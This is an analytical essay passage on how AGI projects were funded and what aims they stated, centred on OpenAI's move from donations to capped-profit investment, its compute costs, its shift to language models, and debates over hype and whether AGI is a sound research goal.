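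Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge in a form they could reason with. His company, Cycorp, later sold its services to businesses and government, and received a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military, as much as OpenCog's whole five-year plan. The survey lists Cyc's aim as humanitarian because the company wrote that AI "makes us humans better". Cyc's design came before both the slogan and the contract, so neither explains it. But the design probably helped to sell the product, since an analyst who has to defend a conclusion needs to see the reasoning behind it.

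Of the nine projects with military connections, all but Cyc said they wanted to advance knowledge. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the projects and their host institutions, not the armed forces, set these aims. That seems right, but it also means a reader could not have guessed from the aims who was paying.

Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company that Suzanne Gildert and Geordie Rose founded in 2018, described its purpose in two ways. One was to build "synthetic humans" that nobody could tell from real people in body, mind or emotion. The other, given on LinkedIn, where companies look for staff and business partners, was to build robots that could "autonomously perform most economically valuable work", nearly the wording of OpenAI's charter. A robot can stack boxes without a convincing face or feelings, so an investor who cared only about the second aim would have had good reason to cut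 part of the first.

NNAISENSE, a Swiss company co-founded by the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, reportedly chose projects for what its system could learn from them, even if others paid better. It also said it was founded to build neural networks for industrial inspection and control. The first survey listed both intellectual and profit aims for the company, but the second, three years later, listed only the intellectual one. The company can hardly have lost interest in profit in that time. Fitzgerald and colleagues found too little explicit evidence of a profit aim to list one.

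Gary Marcus's own company shows how little a stated aim can protect a project. He co-founded Geometric Intelligence in 2014 to work on his ideas about learning from less data. Uber bought it two years later and made it the core of Uber AI Labs, then closed the labs in 2020 while cutting 3,000 jobs during the pandemic. The closure was not evidence for or against Marcus's ideas. Under the three-year rule, Uber AI Labs still appears among the 72 active projects.

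### Whether AGI is a good goal at all

By 2025 far more people were working towards AGI than either survey had counted. That year, sixteen researchers from universities, Google, the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) that the field should give up AGI as its main goal. They objected that people who use the term think they agree when they don't, and that such a vague goal encourages bad science. For instance, a researcher can announce that a model has "imagination" without saying what result would have shown that it doesn't.

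They also argued that definitions of AGI, including the Legg-Hutter measure, contain hidden choices about what is valuable. They thought OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work reduced scientific and social questions to money. One example was a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A drug that saved many lives but earned little would barely count toward that threshold.

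Blili-Hamelin and colleagues objected to generality partly because engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, and nobody can list those conditions for a system meant to do anything. They also argued that the enormous cost of computing lets a few companies set the field's goals, while other disciplines and the people affected have little say. They recommended that researchers pursue many specific goals by many methods, and that computing power be spread more evenly among researchers.

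Blili-Hamelin and colleagues considered the reply that researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead of abandoning the goal. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind had proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, so that people could discuss the risks of each level separately. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out this kind of solution, but they still thought that the term carried too much hype and that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones.

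Decades of research on specific goals had mostly produced narrow programs, while general models now do work that researchers once treated as separate problems. A shared goal also does not force everyone to use the same method. The AGI community of 2010 shared a goal, but OpenCog, NARS and Numenta's software had very little else in common.

But this reply gives the general goal too much credit. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of work on translation in 2017, much of it at Google Brain, which Fitzgerald and colleagues left off their list of AGI projects because it concentrated on narrow AI. So one of the most important steps towards general systems came from people working on a specific problem, and companies that wanted AGI then used the transformer to build much larger models. This supports funding many kinds of research, but not dropping the general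 goal.

The criticism of the definitions is harder to answer. OpenAI alone has published two definitions and reportedly agreed to a third. A system could meet any one of these and fail the other two, so an outsider would learn very little from an announcement that AGI had arrived unless it said which definition was used.

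## OpenAI from 2015: why donations gave way to investment

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the programmer Greg Brockman, the neural network researcher Ilya Sutskever and several colleagues announced it in December 2015, saying it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity and would not have to earn anyone a return. Musk co-chaired it with Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI said that Musk, Altman and other backers, including Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, had committed $1 billion. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion.

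### How much the donors gave

Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them in an email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". OpenAI later disclosed that he had suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the others didn't. The announcement said the laboratory expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, but journalists were soon calling OpenAI a billion-dollar effort.

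The nonprofit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, according to tax filings that TechStory summarised. That is 13 per cent of the pledge, so the $1 billion figure was very misleading. Y Combinator's research arm, one of the named backers, gave nothing. OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million and everyone else gave more than $90 million, which fits the filings, while PBS gives $38 million for Musk. Donors still gave a third more than Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise, and more than five times what Goertzel had wanted for his whole plan.

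The money still wasn't enough. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and that OpenAI then had very little cash left. According to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. The main donors included Hoffman's foundation, the video game executive Gabe Newell, Amazon's cloud business and Good Ventures, which had led an early investment in Vicarious. Jaan Tallinn, whose fund had owned a small part of DeepMind, was among the new donors OpenAI announced when Musk left its board.

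### Why the hardware bill grew

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. Large computer clusters helped, he wrote, but they mattered less than top people. By June 2017 he thought 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI (2024) published both emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during its legal fight with Musk.

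In the meantime, engineers had learned to split one experiment across hundreds of processors. For example, an experiment that would take one graphics processor 1,000 days had once taken just as long at a company with 100 processors, which could only run 100 such experiments side by side. A university could therefore work on problems of the same size, but on fewer of them. With the new methods, the company could finish one experiment in little more than ten days, and the university could no longer keep up. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

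He also thought AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The number of processors therefore limits how big a model they can usefully study. He compared this to physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. He still believed several key ideas were missing, but he expected people with enough hardware to find them.

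In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 graphics processors. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although he thought researchers could ultimately build AGI "with less than $10B in hardware". He did not give a growth rate, but if annual spending had started at $17.5 million and tripled every year, the total would have passed $10 billion in the seventh year.

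His dates were too early. His email said that within three years robotics "should be completely solved", and that AI should prove a long-standing theorem, consistently win programming competitions and chat convincingly. By July 2020, only the chatbots were arguably close. The proof and the competition wins came five or six years after his deadline, and robotics is still unsolved. But he was right that the size of a single experiment would soon decide who could compete.

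### What one system cost to train

OpenAI's main project at the time was a program for *Dota 2*, a fast video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. The program learned by playing against copies of itself. Sutskever liked this method because the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, so the game never becomes too easy, and because nobody has to supply examples of good play.

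OpenAI Five, the version for full teams that OpenAI presented in June 2018, played the equivalent of about 180 years of games every day. It ran on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores in Google's data centres. Public cloud prices at the time were roughly one cent an hour for a core on spare machines and $1.50 an hour for a graphics processor, so the cost was about:

128,000 × $0.01 + 256 × $1.50 = $1,664 an hour

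That is $40,000 a day, or $1.2 million for a month of training. A large customer may have paid less, but the figure covers only one experiment and excludes salaries and failed attempts. A year of training at that rate would have used 29 per cent of what donors gave OpenAI in 2018. The public grant for OpenCog's toy robots would have covered less than nine days.

The program kept improving with more training. In April 2019 it beat the world champions after OpenAI had increased the total training computation about eightfold. This gave OpenAI good reason to want more computers, but its donors had already fallen $50 million short.

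### Donors, investors and Musk

By the summer of 2017, Musk and the other leaders agreed that OpenAI needed a company to raise the money. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. In September he had a company registered for the purpose. Sutskever and Brockman told him that these terms could give him absolute control over an AGI. He broke off the talks the same day and said he would give no more money unless they committed to remaining a nonprofit.

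OpenAI had other possible sources of money. Musk proposed moving the laboratory into Tesla, his car company, where it would immediately have had a $1 billion budget, but the staff did not want to work there. Its leaders also considered selling digital tokens, as SingularityNET had done in December 2017. Musk refused to support this and predicted a massive loss of credibility. Brockman had listed a "government project" as the last stage of OpenAI's development, but he put two question marks in place of a date, which was sensible given what JASON and the White House had just advised.

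In a January 2018 report on his fundraising, Brockman said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Belief in AGI alone had not produced donations on the scale OpenAI needed. Investors, unlike donors, would own a stake that could make them much richer if the project succeeded, which largely explains what OpenAI did next.

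The founders were also thinking about private gain. In their September email to Musk, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the idea of a financial return two or three years later had driven their decisions in the negotiations. Brockman was blunter in his private notes, which Fortune (2026) quoted from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote that month. In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that the assurance would prove to be a lie if they became a company three months later.

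OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and its opponent had good reason to draw attention to Brockman's notes, so neither set of documents is a balanced sample. But the need for money was real. The emails about hardware came before the argument over shares, and Musk also thought the nonprofit had too little money. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The hope of getting rich probably made investment more attractive than other ways of raising the money.

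Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. OpenAI responded by publishing notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk discussed how to turn the nonprofit into a company that would remain "essentially" philanthropic. By the 2026 trial in Oakland, he was asking for up to $134 billion. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that he had dropped his fraud claims days earlier, leaving only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

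On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. Musk called this "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Unless that court revives the case, no court will have decided whether OpenAI's leaders were free to do what they did with the charity that donors had funded.

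### How the return cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure suited it. It created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could own a stake, but their returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment.

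Suppose one of them invested $10 million and the stake eventually earned $3 billion. The investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. If the stake earned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

Even a cap of 100 times the investment mattered if success was unlikely. An investor who put in $10 million, saw a 1 per cent chance of reaching the cap and otherwise expected to lose everything could expect on average to get back only the $10 million, with no return for the wait. With a 10 per cent chance, the average payout would be ten times the investment, equivalent to 26 per cent a year if the money arrives after 10 years, but just under 10 per cent if it takes 25. The first investors must therefore have thought that OpenAI had a much better chance than one in a hundred, or that they could sell their stakes long before there was an AGI.

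Later investors got lower caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor, and that by 2021 Altman was describing them as "single digits". The first round included Khosla Ventures, which had led an investment in Vicarious, but not Microsoft. In return for its $1 billion, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license some technology to pay for its work on AGI and could refuse whenever a licence conflicted with its mission. OpenAI was also moving its computing from Google to Microsoft, so Microsoft could expect to get some of its money back as payment for computing.

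In October 2025, after six and a half years, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, put the nonprofit's holding at about $130 billion. This was 26 per cent of a company worth $500 billion, and roughly a thousand times what donors had given in total. Investors had a strong bargaining position; according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion without the change.

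Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. In a simplified case where the old caps totaled $1 trillion and the nonprofit received only what was left over, it would have received nothing until the first $1 trillion had been paid out.

| Final value of the company | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
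| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement gives the nonprofit much more than the old one if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, but much less if AGI produces more wealth than any company has ever had, which is the case the cap was meant for.

### From *Dota* and robot hands to text

Language was a minor subject at OpenAI in 2017. Sutskever's June update to Musk covered *Dota*, learning new games quickly, a robot hand and self-play, which he called a key path to AGI. The closest thing to language research was a project in which simulated agents invented their own language. In January 2018 Brockman still described competition between simulated agents as OpenAI's credible path.

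That June OpenAI published its first GPT model, which used Google's transformer design. The model learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and then needed only a little extra training for a particular task. In December Altman told Musk about a final *Dota* tournament and several new tricks for the robot hand, then added that OpenAI was "making fast progress on language". He hoped its models would write short stories and hold a good conversation within a year.

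GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and could attempt some tasks without extra training. If a user put "TL;DR" after an article, GPT-2 would produce a summary, because people on the internet often write one after those letters. Its summaries were poor, but the same model also had some ability at many other tasks.

In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers reported that, across language models of very different sizes, each tenfold increase in computing power lowered prediction error by about 11 per cent if it was used efficiently. This dealt with part of the partial-progress problem, because a funder could now estimate how much better the next model would predict text, although not which new abilities it would have. OpenCog had never been able to offer donors such an estimate. OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters,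 that year. DeepMind was slower to put this kind of effort into text.

The older projects ended one by one. OpenAI stopped work on *Dota* after the 2019 victory. The robot hand solved a Rubik's cube that October, almost two years later than Sutskever had promised, but it managed only about one in five of the hardest scrambles. By July 2021 OpenAI had closed the robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, explained that other fields offered far more data to learn from. OpenAI later started a new robotics group.

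### Better results or better sales

The timing supports Zaremba's explanation. OpenAI had its first GPT model nine months before it formed a for-profit company, and Altman was reporting fast progress to Musk while donations still funded the lab. OpenAI also held back the full GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, which a firm desperate for a product would not do. Collecting data with a robot hand is slow, even with help from simulation, while the internet already held more text than OpenAI could use.

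But sales mattered by the time OpenAI closed the robotics team. It had begun selling access to GPT-3 over the internet in June 2020. Customers could use the same model to draft advertisements, answer questions or sort complaints, so OpenAI did not have to build a new product for each use. Nobody would have paid much for a program that played *Dota*, and Vicarious's experience suggests that a robot business needs a lot of capital. Microsoft, as the preferred seller of OpenAI's technology, also had an obvious interest in the text models.

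It seems most likely that better results drew OpenAI to language, and that the prospect of revenue then led it to leave little money for anything else. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model that can do many tasks interests people who want AGI and is also cheap to sell to many kinds of customer. Unlike OpenCog's clients, OpenAI's customers paid for the general system itself, so earning money and pursuing the research required nearly the same work.

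### What investors thought after 2019

The investors in Prague had wanted to see a clear end to the research before they funded it. The terms OpenAI's backers accepted show how far that attitude changed.

| Date | Money | What the payer got |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | $133.2 million in gifts | No financial return |
| July 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | A capped return and a preferred place in selling the technology |
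| 2025 | $30 billion from SoftBank | Shares without a cap |

SoftBank's investment alone was 225 times as large as all the donations. By then investors could see revenue without waiting for an AGI. OpenAI's revenue in 2026 is about $50 billion, but it lost an estimated $9 billion in 2025, so its owners are still funding it in the expectation of later profits.

The broadest yearly totals come from Stanford University's AI Index, which counts corporate investment in AI worldwide, including takeovers and share sales. The total was about $100 billion in 2019 and $360 billion in 2021. It fell to $200 billion in 2023, recovered to $250 billion in 2024, and more than doubled to roughly $580 billion in 2025. No total for the whole of 2026 exists yet.

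These figures are a poor measure of belief in AGI. They include money for driverless cars, medical software and many other narrow systems, and they peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT, when borrowing was cheap and investors were buying technology companies of every kind. The money OpenAI received is better evidence because its backers knew they were paying for an attempt at AGI, though even they may have cared more about the products.

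### Promises that nobody can check yet

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a less flattering account of the same change. It describes "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so nobody can show now that the promise is false. Ordinary hype promises something soon and fades when the product disappoints. Investment makes the promise of deep hype look more credible, which attracts more investors. Venture capital suits this process because a fund can profit when other people's expectations rise, even if the technology never arrives.

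Belsunces Gonçalves adds that vaguely defined technologies survive disappointment better than precisely defined ones. If somebody promises a new kind of insulin and it doesn't work, everyone can see the failure. OpenAI's history partly fits this claim, since the organisation switched its favoured route from self-play to text without having to change its stated goal. A company founded to build robot hands would have had to explain such a switch. The $1 billion announcement also fits the claim, since Musk chose the number for the impression it would make.

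The account works less well for the AGI community as a whole. Goertzel's promises were as grand as any, but they raised very little for OpenCog. If vague and enormous promises were enough, capital should have arrived long before 2019. Investors came in large numbers only after they could try out for themselves what language models had begun to do. *Deep Hype* is a theoretical work based on statements by industry leaders, and it does not test whether those statements attracted money beyond what demonstrations and revenue would have attracted anyway. Its account may still explain why valuations run so far ahead of profits.

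### Whether language models crowd out other research

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, said in a 2024 podcast interview that OpenAI had probably delayed AGI by five to ten years. He said its success had led other leading laboratories to stop publishing their best work, and that language models had drawn attention and money away from every other approach.

Chollet's view follows from his definition of intelligence. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), he defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and argues that developers can "buy" good performance with enough data. A student who scores 90 per cent after memorising thousands of old exam papers may be worse at unfamiliar problems than one who scores 70 per cent after a week of study. If investors reward only the score, they will keep paying for more data, and a team whose system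 learns more efficiently but scores lower will look like a failure.

The usual reply is that total funding has grown so much that other approaches can lose share and still gain money. If research spending rises from $100 to $1,000 and the share for alternatives falls from 20 to 5 per cent, their funding rises from $20 to $50. Some of the best-known critics of language models have benefited from this growth. Chollet left Google and in 2025 announced a laboratory, Ndea, to combine deep learning with programs that write other programs. LeCun's new company, which aims to build models of the physical world, raised about $1 billion in 2026, whereas in 2010 no investor would have offered anyone in the AGI community even $25 million.

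But research also needs skilled people, who are limited in number and take years to train. Brockman wrote in 2018 that when OpenAI lost a recruit, it was almost always over pay. A university group with three times its old budget may find that salaries and processors cost five times as much. Students also tend to choose the subject with the most jobs. The growth in spending therefore shows only that crowding out was not inevitable. The crowding-out argument is also mainly about unknown researchers with unfashionable ideas, so famous critics who can raise a billion dollars are weak evidence against it.

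Chollet's estimate of five to ten lost years is much harder to defend. It holds only if one of the neglected approaches would have worked, and those approaches made slow progress even in the 2010s, when no money was going to language models. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored more than 75 per cent on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet had designed so that memorised skill would not help much, and he called the result a genuine breakthrough. OpenAI had built o3 by giving a language model much more training in reasoning.

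His complaint about secrecy has held up better, and extra spending does not resolve it. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT a year later. A company that made an equally important discovery now would have billions of investors' dollars at stake and a strong reason to keep the discovery secret.
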